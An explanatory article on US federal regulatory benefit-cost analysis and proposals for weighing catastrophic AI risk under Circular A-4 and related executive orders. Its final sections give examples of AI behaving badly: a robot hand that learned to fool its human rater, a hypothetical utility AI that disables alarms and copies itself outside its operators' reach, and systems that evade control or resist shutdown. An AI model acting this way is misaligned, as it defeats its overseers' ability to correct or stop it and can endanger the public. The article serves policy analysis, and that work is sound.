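# AI as a catastrophic or existential risk in US federal regulatory analysis

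## How federal agencies weigh the costs and benefits of rules

US federal agencies write the detailed rules that put acts of Congress into effect. For larger rules, they must also estimate the benefits and costs to the public. They use benefit-cost analysis (BCA), adding up a policy's expected gains and losses, in money where possible, and comparing the totals across alternatives. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees this work and issues guidance on it, chiefly in Circular A-4.

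Since 2022 legal scholars have proposed that federal guidance also tell agencies how to analyse actions that affect catastrophic or existential risks. In this literature, a catastrophic risk is a threat of harm on a civilisational scale, and an existential risk is a threat of human extinction. One example is artificial intelligence (AI) that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. These remain proposals, and the Circular in force in late 2026, which dates from 2003, has no provision on catastrophic risk. Any such provision would work through the procedures that agencies already follow for a major rule.

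### From draft rule to publication

*Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in September 1993, sets the procedure for weighing a rule's costs and benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), runs the process. The order replaced a 1981 order from President Reagan that had the same basic requirement. Under it, agencies should regulate only where a statute requires it, where they need to interpret the law, or where there is a compelling public need, such as a serious market failure. They must compare alternatives, including not regulating, and choose the one with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another approach.

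An agency that wants to require automatic cut-off switches on portable heaters, for example, first has to identify the problem and explain why buyers and manufacturers have not solved it themselves. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025), writing as acting head of OIRA, told agencies not to assume that a market has failed or that a single intervention would correct the failure.

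The agency then puts the rule on a list of planned actions and marks whether it considers the rule "significant". OIRA has ten working days to overrule a judgement that a rule is not significant. A rule is significant if it may:

- have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or do material harm to the economy or a sector of it, to jobs, to the environment, to public health or safety, or to state, local or tribal governments;
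- interfere with another agency's actions;
- materially alter the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programmes;
- raise novel legal or policy issues.

For every significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits. A rule in the first category also requires a full regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives, with figures where feasible, and explains why the agency prefers the chosen option. The $100 million threshold counts benefits as well as costs, so a rule that costs little can cross it if its expected benefits are large.

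OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and White House offices, and normally has 90 days to finish its review. OMB's director can extend the period once by up to 30 days, and the agency head can ask for longer. OIRA may then clear the draft, with or without changes, or return it to the agency for reconsideration. The agency may also withdraw it. Clark listed inadequate analysis among the grounds for return. Disputes that OIRA cannot settle go to the President or Vice President.

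The agency may not publish the rule until OIRA's review ends or the time allowed for it runs out. It then publishes a proposal, takes public comments, usually for at least 60 days, revises the text and submits the final version for another review. When it publishes the rule, it must release its analysis and identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion.

Clinton's order leaves agencies some room for judgement. It calls for a reasoned determination that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs, whereas Reagan's had required that they "outweigh" them, and it acknowledges that some effects are hard to quantify but still essential to consider. It does not cover rules on military or foreign affairs functions, except those on procurement or on imports or exports of non-defence goods. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, which governs only the internal management of the executive branch, but courts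 can still review the rule itself under other law.

### What an impact analysis contains

Every estimate starts from a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule, which may differ from conditions before it. If manufacturers are already adding cut-off switches to heaters, the agency can count the benefits of a rule requiring the switches only for heaters that would otherwise have gone without them. When a rule is the first to implement a new statute, the agency uses a baseline without the statute, so that the analysis includes the statute's effects.

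Agencies have to report both the effects that analysts express in dollars (monetised effects) and those they describe in words or physical units (unmonetised effects). When a landlord fits a handrail, for example, the builder's bill is a monetised effect, and an elderly tenant's relief at no longer dreading the stairs is an unmonetised one.

Agencies treat transfers as a separate category from costs and benefits. A transfer moves money from one party to another without using up resources, as when a parent pays a child's phone bill, so it cancels out in the total. *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 proposal by Leiserson, shows how much this convention can matter with an example from tax policy. In 2024 the Treasury announced actions against a tax-avoidance strategy used by certain large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration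 later moved to reverse one part of that initiative, the only material effect reported in its analysis was that businesses would save $163 million in compliance costs. The analysis did not count any lost tax revenue because it was a transfer.

To value preventing deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people are willing to pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death averted. Suppose 100,000 cyclists would each pay $100 for a helmet that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. The helmets would be expected to prevent one death, and the cyclists together would pay $10 million for them, so their VSL is $10 million. Because the VSL reflects how people trade money against small risks, it does not put a price on any particular person's life and is a poor guide to what someone would pay to escape certain death.

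Discounting converts future sums into present ones. At 3% interest, $74 in the bank today grows to about $100 in ten years, so an analyst using that rate treats a $100 benefit ten years away as worth $74 now. In general, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. The choice of rate matters modestly over a decade and enormously over a century:

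| A $1 billion benefit arriving in | Present value at 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $508 million | $744 million | $820 million |
| 50 years | $34 million | $228 million | $372 million |
| 100 years | $1.2 million | $52 million | $138 million |

Break-even analysis helps when one important quantity is unknown, such as when an agency knows what a rule will cost but cannot value what it will achieve. The agency calculates how large the benefit, or the cut in risk, must be to justify the cost, and then considers whether an effect of that size is plausible. Similarly, a traveller considering a $60 annual railcard that saves $4 a trip needs to judge only whether they will take at least 15 trips that year.

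### Circular A-4 in its 2003 form

Executive Order 12866 requires an analysis but gives few instructions for carrying it out. OMB supplied more detailed instructions in Circular A-4, which it issued on 17 September 2003.

Agencies following the Circular report their results at two discount rates, 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects how consumers trade spending now against spending later, and OMB derived it from the real return on long-term government debt. The higher rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private investment and is meant for rules whose costs displace such investment. If a rule has important effects on future generations, an agency may also calculate results at a lower but still positive rate. At 7%, preventing a billion dollars of damage a century from now justifies spending only slightly more than a million dollars today (see table).

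The Circular requires more rigorous analysis of uncertainty for larger rules. For many rules, the agency need only vary its main assumptions and show how the results change. Once a rule's annual effects exceed $1 billion, the agency must carry out a formal probabilistic analysis. It assigns a probability distribution to each important uncertain quantity, combines the distributions, often by computer simulation, and reports the resulting range of net benefits and the likelihood of each part of that range. When the science is too weak to support any probabilities, the agency may present separate scenarios without assigning probabilities to them, for instance one in which a chemical causes cancer at low doses and another in which it does not.

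These instructions are hard to follow together for a rule aimed at a possible catastrophe. The stakes could easily put such a rule above the $1 billion threshold, where the Circular calls for formal probabilities, but those probabilities may be unavailable.

### The 2023 revision and its withdrawal

The 2003 Circular remained in effect for twenty years. In April 2023 President Biden ordered a modernisation of regulatory review, and OMB published a draft replacement. Eight peer reviewers and the public commented on the draft, and OMB issued the final version, which was more than 90 pages long, on 9 November 2023.

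The most visible change was to the discount rates. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2.0% for effects up to 2079, falling in steps to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. OMB planned to update the figures every three years. A falling rate gives the distant future even more weight than the constant 2% rate in the table.

Other changes affected whose gains and losses count. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), agencies could in some cases include effects on non-citizens living abroad, and should then normally add a separate estimate for US citizens and residents. Agencies could also give more weight to a dollar for a poor person than to a dollar for a rich one. OMB recommended an elasticity of 1.4, which makes a dollar count about 2.6 times as much for someone with half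 the reference income. Agencies still had to publish the unweighted totals.

The revision also removed the presumption of risk neutrality, under which a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion count as equally bad. It contained some language on catastrophic risks.

Susan Dudley, who headed OIRA under President George W. Bush, and W. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for his work on the VSL, objected that the revision tilted results towards regulation. They are right about one common kind of rule, which imposes costs now and brings benefits later, because any cut in the discount rate raises its net benefits. Counting foreigners' gains also raises a rule's net benefits when Americans bear the cost. But the old settings might have been tilted against regulation, so these effects don't show that the new results were biased.

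*Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made the broader argument that choosing a discount rate is an ethical decision and that OMB's method of choosing it was arbitrary. It acknowledged that OMB had used the same method to reach 3% in 2003 and condemned that figure too, so its objection is not a reason to prefer the old Circular to the new one.

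OMB and its defenders replied that the evidence had changed. Over the 30 years before the draft, the average real return on long-term government debt was 1.7% by OMB's estimate, well below the 3% that the same method had produced in 2003. OMB said it dropped the 7% rate because of advances in economics, and described the survey behind its income weights as the most comprehensive and up-to-date available. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of the eight peer reviewers, also thought a revision was justified, though with caveats. This reply seems strongest on the lower consumer rate, where OMB was updating an old calculation. But income weights built a judgement about fairness into the total, and better data alone cannot settle whether that judgement belongs there.

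The dispute soon lost its practical importance. The new Circular had applied to proposed rules since 1 March 2024 and to most final rules only since 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one.

### Offsets for new costs

Executive Order 14192 also created a second test, separate from BCA. An agency that proposes or issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal and offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs (Federal Register, 2025). For fiscal year 2025, the combined cost of new and repealed rules had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026, OMB's director gives each agency an annual cost allowance, which may permit an increase in costs or require a reduction.

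*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) applies the offset requirement to significant final rules and significant guidance documents that impose any net cost. Agencies convert costs and savings to present values at a 7% discount rate. In one example, an agency takes ten deregulatory actions that save $200 million, issues one rule that costs $150 million, and banks the remaining $50 million in savings for later use.

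Benefits are not counted in this account. If the $150 million rule prevented $2 billion of damage, the agency would still need the ten repeals and the $150 million in savings. The agency usually cannot reduce the required savings by reclassifying a benefit as a saving, either. For example, agencies that have traditionally counted the medical savings from safety rules as benefits must continue to do so. Clark also stated that the order does not change how agencies consider benefits under Executive Order 12866. A rule can therefore pass its BCA easily and still have to wait for offsets.

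The order exempts regulations that concern military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions. Clark's guidance defines the security exemptions narrowly. The agency's BCA has to show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and for a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip the usual notice and public comment. An agency therefore could not exempt an AI rule simply by calling AI a security threat. Rules that respond to emergencies may also qualify for relief, but in most cases this means more time to find the offsets.

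Agencies have found it difficult to repeal ten rules for each new one. During his first term Trump required two repeals per new rule and agencies managed more than five, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump demands agencies kill regulations faster*. In October 2025 OMB tried to speed up the repeals. OIRA now aims to review within 28 days, rather than the usual limit of 90, deregulatory actions that need a factual record, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*.

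### Review of the independent agencies

Clinton's order required independent regulatory agencies to take part in regulatory planning but left them out of OIRA's review of individual rules. These agencies include the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress designed many of them to have some independence from the President.

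Executive Order 14215, of 18 February 2025, ended that exclusion by changing the definition of an agency in Executive Order 12866. Clark's April guidance gave the newly covered agencies until 21 April 2025 to comply in full. They must now send OIRA their planned actions, including guidance documents, at every stage and supply an impact analysis when the effects are large enough. The Federal Reserve keeps an exemption for monetary policy but not for its supervision of banks. Executive Order 14192 covers the same agencies, so they also have to find offsets.

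Under the April guidance, OIRA also now interprets "novel legal or policy issues" in the significance test in light of the major questions doctrine. Under this Supreme Court doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. An ambitious AI rule based on an old, general statute could therefore draw review even if its economic effects were small.

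### The guidance in force in late 2026

Executive Order 12866, as amended, remains the main order on regulatory review, and the 2003 Circular A-4 is the guidance on how to do the analysis. The official evidence for the Circular's status dates mostly from early 2025, and includes the President's instruction to reinstate it and Clark's April guidance, which refers agencies to Circular A-4. Clark's description of the Circular recognisably matches the 2003 text, with results summarised at discount rates of 3% and 7% and baselines called "pre-statute" and "post-statute", terms OMB had replaced in the final 2023 version. In October 2026 Leiserson still described mandatory benefit-cost analysis and OIRA review as current practice, and proposed exempting tax and transfer rules from both.

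It is unclear whether OMB is preparing another revision. Clark expected to revise his April guidance as OIRA gained experience, but that document mainly concerns how the independent agencies enter review. OMB can issue a new Circular without an act of Congress. It replaced the 2003 text on its own authority in 2023, and the President ordered the 2003 text reinstated fifteen months later. A future administration could therefore add a catastrophic-risk provision, and its successor could remove it just as quickly.

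## What a catastrophic-risk provision would require

Draft wording for such a provision has existed since 2022. In 2021, President Biden directed OMB to recommend changes to regulatory review, including ways to promote "the interests of future generations", and a new Circular A-4 looked likely to follow. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), ran a writing competition to produce text OMB could use.

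Entrants had until 31 July 2022 to propose how agencies could account for changes in the probability of human extinction, changes in the probability of catastrophic public harm, or the interests of future generations. The organisers listed AI among the threats, along with pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons. Each entry needed a page of proposed language for Circular A-4 or related guidance, plus an essay of up to 10,000 words defending it. The organisers discouraged proposals to change the general discount rate, which they thought scholars had already debated heavily. They used a grant from the FTX Future Fund to set aside $72,500 in prizes, including $10,000 for finalists whom the revised Circular cited or whose language it largely adopted. Three judges, two of them law professors, chose six winners.

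The project published several working papers on the subject that September. In two of them, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Daniel Farber disagreed about what an agency should do when it cannot reliably estimate the probability of a disaster. In a third, *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), Livermore proposed that OIRA lead a government-wide search for measures that would address catastrophic risks and pass a benefit-cost analysis.

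### An amendment, a set of principles and an executive order

According to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile AI, mitigating pandemics, or preventing bioterrorism. Phillips-Robins attributed this partly to neglect, since agencies rarely put such risks on their agendas, and partly to the difficulty of analyzing them. The essay proposes two tools for getting these risks onto agency agendas and one for analyzing them.

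| Instrument | What it covers | What agencies would do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to Circular A-4 | Rules that need a regulatory analysis | Quantify costs and benefits, and make a case in words | OIRA can return a rule whose analysis is inadequate |
| Principles | All work of all departments and agencies | Look for relevant risks and for ways to reduce them | Voluntary |
| Executive order | Agencies whose work touches on such risks | Send OIRA a risk plan every year | Compulsory reporting, with no duty to act on the report |

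The amendment would cover rules that aim to reduce a catastrophic risk, such as a safety-testing requirement for AI developers. It would also cover rules with another purpose that might affect such a risk, such as one that let AI systems run parts of the power grid to save money. Phillips-Robins wanted to keep agencies from approving rules like the grid one without considering remote dangers. The amendment was also meant to keep reviewers from demanding more definite proof of a testing requirement's benefits than anyone could supply, given how much uncertainty any policy against an unprecedented disaster involves.

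For both rules, the agency would carry out a quantified BCA that reflects the uncertainty in its main assumptions and allows for fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes may be far more likely than a bell curve would suggest. It would also have to justify each rule in words, which matters most when the total depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Suppose the testing requirement costs $100 million a year, and the agency values the disaster it might prevent at $500 trillion. If the rule cuts the annual chance of disaster by one in a million, its expected annual benefit is $500 million and it passes easily. If the cut is one in ten million, the benefit is $50 million and the rule fails. The agency could not tell from the available evidence which probability is right, so its written justification would have to explain how the tests would catch a dangerous system and what developers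 would do next.

Phillips-Robins considered the precautionary principle as an alternative to BCA. Under this principle, regulators act aggressively against extreme threats even when they do not know the probability. Phillips-Robins rejected it on theoretical grounds and because BCA is so entrenched in the federal government that an attempt to replace it would probably fail.

The amendment has a narrow reach, as Phillips-Robins acknowledges. Circular A-4 governs rulemaking, and much of what the government does about catastrophic risks involves no rule. The essay's examples are safety procedures for nuclear weapons and guidelines for funding research on dangerous pathogens. An agency's decision to fund AI research, or to adopt an AI system for its own staff, would often fall outside the Circular for the same reason. The amendment also has no effect until an agency proposes a rule, so an agency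 that has never thought about AI risk would have nothing to analyse.

The principles are meant to fill both gaps. Under them, every department and agency should keep a register of the catastrophic and existential risks relevant to its work, look for ways to reduce them, and use the Circular's methods outside rulemaking. It also should not dismiss a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off. Some agencies use such cut-offs, and the Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Because the principles are voluntary, an agency could keep its cut-off. Phillips-Robins modelled the principles' role on earlier White House efforts, including the Obama administration's non-binding principles on emerging technologies.

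The executive order would add an obligation. Each agency with relevant risks would send OIRA an annual Catastrophic and Existential Risk Plan containing:

- an assessment of the risks relevant to its work;
- expert estimates of their probability and magnitude, with the uncertainties;
- proposals for reducing them, which could include new rules or recommendations to Congress.

Publishing the plans is supposed to give them influence by alerting Congress and the public to risks that an agency has identified and done nothing about. But Phillips-Robins also reports that the existing planning duties in Executive Order 12866, such as annual priority-setting meetings, have become "rote" and have little practical effect. A yearly risk plan could easily become rote too, particularly if agencies can decide that no catastrophic risk is relevant to them. Public reports may attract more outside pressure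 than internal meetings do, but the essay gives no evidence that they would change what agencies do.

Phillips-Robins wrote the draft language for inclusion in whatever order Biden issued to carry out his 2021 memorandum. It would have required every affected agency to report each year, but the order Biden signed in April 2023 contained no such duty. Congress had already passed a narrower requirement, which applies to one department. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a detailed assessment of catastrophic and existential risks.

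### Wording from environmental review

Under the Phillips-Robins amendment, an agency quantifies a catastrophe and then qualifies the numbers. Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) starts from cases of deep uncertainty, in which the agency has no reliable probability. Its examples of disasters that are hard to quantify because they have never happened include runaway AI and climate tipping points.

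The 2003 Circular's only guidance for such cases is a short passage on using scenarios without probabilities. Farber thinks scenarios are the right tool, but objects that the Circular gives agencies no advice on how to construct or use them. He thinks deep uncertainty became an afterthought in regulatory analysis, even though a remote catastrophe can matter far more than all the routine effects of a rule.

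His replacement text, which Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* reproduces in full, applies whenever an agency cannot quantify the likelihood of an outcome with confidence. The agency would then have to provide:

- a statement that it cannot quantify the likelihood with reasonable confidence;
- an explanation of why the outcome matters to the assessment of the rule;
- a summary of the credible scientific evidence on the rule's reasonably foreseeable effects;
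- its own evaluation of those effects, using theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept.

Catastrophic outcomes count as "reasonably foreseeable" even when they are unlikely, but the analysis must be supported by credible scientific evidence, avoid "pure conjecture", and stay within the "rule of reason", a legal standard under which agencies need not consider every imaginable possibility.

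If the outcome needs fuller analysis, the agency would consult OMB about how to proceed, and would at least describe alternative scenarios and explain how it chose them. It could also consider formal decision methods. Farber's text mentions α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases; robust decision making, which tests policies against hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find policies that hold up in most of them; and safe minimum standards, which rule out options known to be dangerous. Farber does not favour any of these methods, having found no consensus on which works best. The agency should also consider any provision on uncertainty in the governing statute, such as a requirement for an adequate margin of safety.

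The evidence requirement would probably be the hardest for an AI rule to meet. If experiments have shown that AI systems sometimes evade their operators' controls, an agency could cite them as credible scientific evidence of that behaviour. But a catastrophe would require several further steps, such as the system gaining access to critical infrastructure and resisting attempts to shut it down. Opponents could call those steps conjecture, and Farber's text does not specify how many of the steps leading to a catastrophe the evidence must cover.

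When experts disagree widely, an agency could comply more honestly with Farber's text than with the Phillips-Robins amendment, because it would not have to produce a figure that nobody believes. But decision makers would have less to weigh against the costs. Two scenarios, one with a disaster and one without, cannot show whether a $100 million rule is worthwhile unless someone also judges how seriously to take the disaster. Farber wants elected or appointed officials to make that judgment openly. Phillips-Robins thinks they will rely on an implicit probability whether they admit it or not.

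Farber adapted the core of his text from a regulation of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw how agencies write environmental impact statements. He chose it partly because many agencies already knew the language and courts had interpreted it. Many rules that need a BCA also need an environmental review, so agencies could have reused part of the work. He also thought that familiar language with references to decision science was more likely to persuade an economics-minded OIRA than an appeal to intuition.

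Most of those advantages are now gone. In January 2025 President Trump told the Council to propose rescinding its environmental-review regulations. The Council removed all of them effective 11 April 2025, including the one Farber had used. The underlying statute remains, and agencies now follow their own procedures under it. Judges can still consult the old decisions, but those decisions interpret a regulation that no longer exists. OMB could still adopt Farber's wording, but could no longer present it as an extension of what agencies already do.

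### Catastrophe in the 2023 draft

OMB's draft *Circular A-4*, published in April 2023, was much more modest than either proposal. It had no section on catastrophic risk, and its main reference to the subject was a footnote to a passage on how far into the future an analysis should look. *Planned updates to U.S. regulatory analysis methods*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both the passage and the footnote.

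In the footnote, OMB advised that when an agency assesses the benefits of a regulation that might prevent a catastrophic event, "it may be appropriate" to count the long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as the near-term effects on the people it would harm first. For example, if a rule lowered the chance of a pandemic, an agency could count the harm to people born decades later into a poorer society as well as the deaths in the first year.

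The footnote allowed but did not require agencies to consider later generations, so an agency that ignored them would still have complied. It also covered only half of what Phillips-Robins had proposed, addressing the benefits of preventing a catastrophe but not rules that might make one more likely. It would not have applied, for example, to a rule allowing AI to control the power grid.

OMB was firmer in the footnoted passage. An analysis had to cover a long enough period to include all the important benefits and costs likely to result from the rule, and an agency could not shorten that period just because later effects were harder to estimate. OMB's companion *Preamble* (2023) added that if a rule's largest effects were more than 30 years away, an analysis that omitted them would be insufficient.

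The draft's advice on break-even analysis also mentioned catastrophes. OMB recognised that an agency might be able to estimate the harm from a catastrophe but not how much a rule would change its probability. The agency could then calculate how much the rule would have to reduce that probability to produce positive net benefits, or to change which option came out best. For example, if a dam failure would cause $50 billion of damage and an inspection rule costs $5 million a year, the rule breaks even if it cuts the annual chance of failure by 1 in 10,000. Engineers could then discuss whether inspections are likely to achieve that.

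For AI this was probably the more useful of the two passages, because it let agencies proceed without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. It also falls between the two 2022 proposals. The agency calculates a number, as Phillips-Robins wanted, but does not have to claim to know the actual risk, which was Farber's concern. The agency must still put a figure on the harm and judge whether the required reduction in risk is plausible.

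Other parts of the draft did not mention catastrophe but could have supported a rule of this kind. OMB warned that when an agency cannot express important effects in money, the option with the highest monetised total may not be the best one. Agencies were to explain why those effects mattered and how they might change the ranking of the options.

### What LawAI asked OMB to change

LawAI's June comment on the draft, *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023), welcomed the footnote and asked OMB to make it harder to avoid.

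They first suggested a minimum time frame for every analysis. The draft let each agency set the time frame based on which effects it considered important, and people tend to underestimate rare disasters, especially distant ones. With a minimum, an agency might still conclude that the long-run effects were negligible or too uncertain to estimate, but only after examining them.

They also wanted OMB to define two words in the draft's main instruction, which covered "important" benefits and costs "likely" to result from a rule. In ordinary English, an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance is not likely, so an analyst could leave out a catastrophe with that probability even if it would kill tens of millions of people. Winter and his co-authors asked OMB to make clear that both words include potential catastrophic and existential threats, however low their probability. This would have corrected a weakness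 in the draft, since the footnote could do little if agencies could use the sentence above it to justify leaving the catastrophe out. But the proposal set no lower limit. Almost any rule could have some remote connection to a disaster, and agencies would have needed a test such as Farber's requirement of credible evidence to keep the task manageable.

Winter and colleagues argued that rules should automatically qualify for a full analysis under the material-harm test in Executive Order 12866 if they might increase or reduce catastrophic or existential risk, or if they have a reasonable chance of causing irreversible harm to future generations. They were thinking partly of apparently minor rules with major unintended consequences.

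A rule that makes a disaster more likely fits the order's language fairly well, because it may harm public safety. A rule that makes a disaster less likely does not meet the harm test, so it would have to qualify through the size of its effects. But the agency cannot tell whether the expected benefits are large enough to require a full analysis until it has done some of that analysis. Automatic review would remove this problem but would add work and delay to rules intended to make people safer.

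The comment also asked OMB to require agencies to report how a rule's benefits and costs fall on different groups, including future generations where possible. It requested more guidance on irreversible outcomes and on uncertainty about models, which the draft had mostly confined to a footnote. One of its examples of an irreversible outcome was the release of an advanced AI system's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot get them back. For irreversible decisions, the draft suggested "real options" analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open, but Winter and his co-authors thought agencies needed more help to use it.

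They also asked OMB to consider a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms. Discounting rests partly on the idea that people can invest a resource today and have more of it later. If a rule allows something irreplaceable to be destroyed, nothing is left to invest. They acknowledged the objection, raised by the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell, that a zero rate can lead governments to postpone protective programmes and can leave future generations less prosperous. At a zero rate, saving a life in 50 years counts as much as saving one now, so governments may prefer to wait if waiting is cheaper.

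They praised British government guidance for including catastrophic risk in its discount rate, but this weakens their case. The British formula adds a term, *L*, for the yearly chance of an event so devastating that it wipes out the returns from all policies. A higher *L* raises the discount rate, so future benefits count for less. If *L* is 1%, a benefit a century away has only about 37% of the value it would have without the term. This makes sense for a road or a school, which may not survive to be useful. It is a poor fit for a rule that aims to prevent the devastating event, because such a rule would lower *L*, and using a fixed *L* assumes that no policy can change the danger.

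### The final text

With the final Circular, OMB (2023) explained its decisions and responded to the comments and peer reviews in a separate document. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi complained that OMB had made only minor changes in response to extensive peer review. The footnote and the break-even passage therefore probably survived in much the same form, although his remark is too general to confirm this for a single footnote.

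OMB moved some way towards LawAI's position on the time frame. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, OMB's final text required agencies to extend the analysis far enough into the future to account for all benefits and costs. It did not set a fixed minimum period, so if an analyst never lists a remote catastrophe among a rule's effects, the analysis can end early and still appear complete.

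OMB did not adopt the zero discount rate LawAI sought. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final long-term rates never fell below 1.1%, and OMB raised the default rate for nearer effects above the draft's 1.7%. The Circular could not have established automatic review by itself, because the tests for a full analysis are in Executive Order 12866, which only the President can amend. OIRA does have some discretion in deciding which rules meet those tests.

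Agencies had little time to use any of this before the 2003 version returned, including the scenario passage that Farber had criticised. That version also suggests that agencies supplement their discounted figures with an explicit discussion of how a rule affects future generations. An agency writing an AI rule in late 2026 can therefore still describe a catastrophe and its consequences for later generations, but the Circular does not specifically require it to.

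## When an uncontrolled or hostile AI system counts as a catastrophic risk

Before an agency can apply a catastrophic-risk provision to AI, it needs to know what kind of danger it faces and how large a disaster the provision covers. The kind of danger matters because a rule that stops criminals from using an AI system may do nothing about a system that acts on its own.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

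A city's water utility might let an AI system run its pumps and chemical dosing. It would be misuse if an angry employee used the system to poison the supply, and a malfunction if the system misread a faulty sensor and added too much chlorine.

A misaligned system pursues a goal other than the one its operators intended. For example, a system told to cut a utility's costs might learn that alarms lead to expensive repairs and switch the alarms off. It becomes uncontrolled if the operators can no longer stop or correct it, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers outside the utility. A hostile system has goals that involve harming people or defeating their attempts to restrain it. Many misaligned systems remain under control because someone notices the problem and turns them off, and an uncontrolled system need not be hostile.

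Misalignment can look like malfunction. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the Department of Homeland Security, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball, and a human observer rewarded it for success. Nothing had broken, but the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grabbed it. In another experiment, researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a driverless car's vision system failed to recognise it. A better vision system would solve the stop-sign problem, but a more capable robot hand with the same reward might only become better at fooling the observer.

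Other researchers also separate these dangers. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) distinguishes malicious uses from an irreversible loss of human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* advises policymakers to ask anyone proposing a policy whether they are worried about accidents, misuse or loss of control, and whether the actor is a person, a person working with AI, or the AI itself.

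In a benefit-cost analysis, the estimated benefit of a rule depends on which AI risks it reduces. Suppose that misuse accounts for three quarters of the total risk from AI, and that a rule restricting access to powerful models halves the risk from misuse. The rule would cut the total risk by 37.5%. An agency that credited it with halving the total would overstate its benefit by a third.

The answers also affect which agency should act. The FBI already investigates people who plan biological attacks. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees trading firms such as Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a glitch in its new software. Responsibility for uncontrolled AI is less clear. The most obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, a draft bill from June 2026 would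 formally establish CAISI and assign it to write voluntary standards.

Some cases will not fit into one category. For example, a criminal might release an AI agent to steal money and then lose control of it. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) says that weak oversight, normally a vulnerability that somebody else exploits, could turn a very capable system into the threat itself. In such cases an agency can still ask which step its rule would prevent.

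### How large the disaster has to be

Phillips-Robins's test covers threats with the potential to kill at least tens of millions of people. Phillips-Robins cites an earlier scholar's suggestion that a disaster killing ten million people would be catastrophic but one killing ten thousand would not. Covid-19, with an estimated death toll of 22 million when Phillips-Robins wrote, meets the test, while nuclear plant accidents and most terrorist attacks do not.

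This test depends on the harm a threat could do, and its likelihood is considered in the analysis that follows. An AI system with even a remote chance of causing tens of millions of deaths would therefore count. The essay analyzes catastrophic and existential risks the same way because policies that guard against one will generally guard against the other.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It sets no minimum number of deaths. The definitions in Title 6 of the U.S. Code reserve "existential risk" for human extinction. The Act's examples of threats do not name AI, but they include "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, which is broad enough to cover misuse, malfunction and loss of control.

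The Act's definition of a threat is broader than its definition of a risk. Earlier Senate wording required global harm to civilisation, or extinction. The enacted version also includes the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", which need not be worldwide. Read literally, it would cover an AI system that could disable the US power grid for months, even if other countries were unaffected.

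State laws on AI set a much lower bar. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. According to a California Assembly analysis, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

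- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades control.

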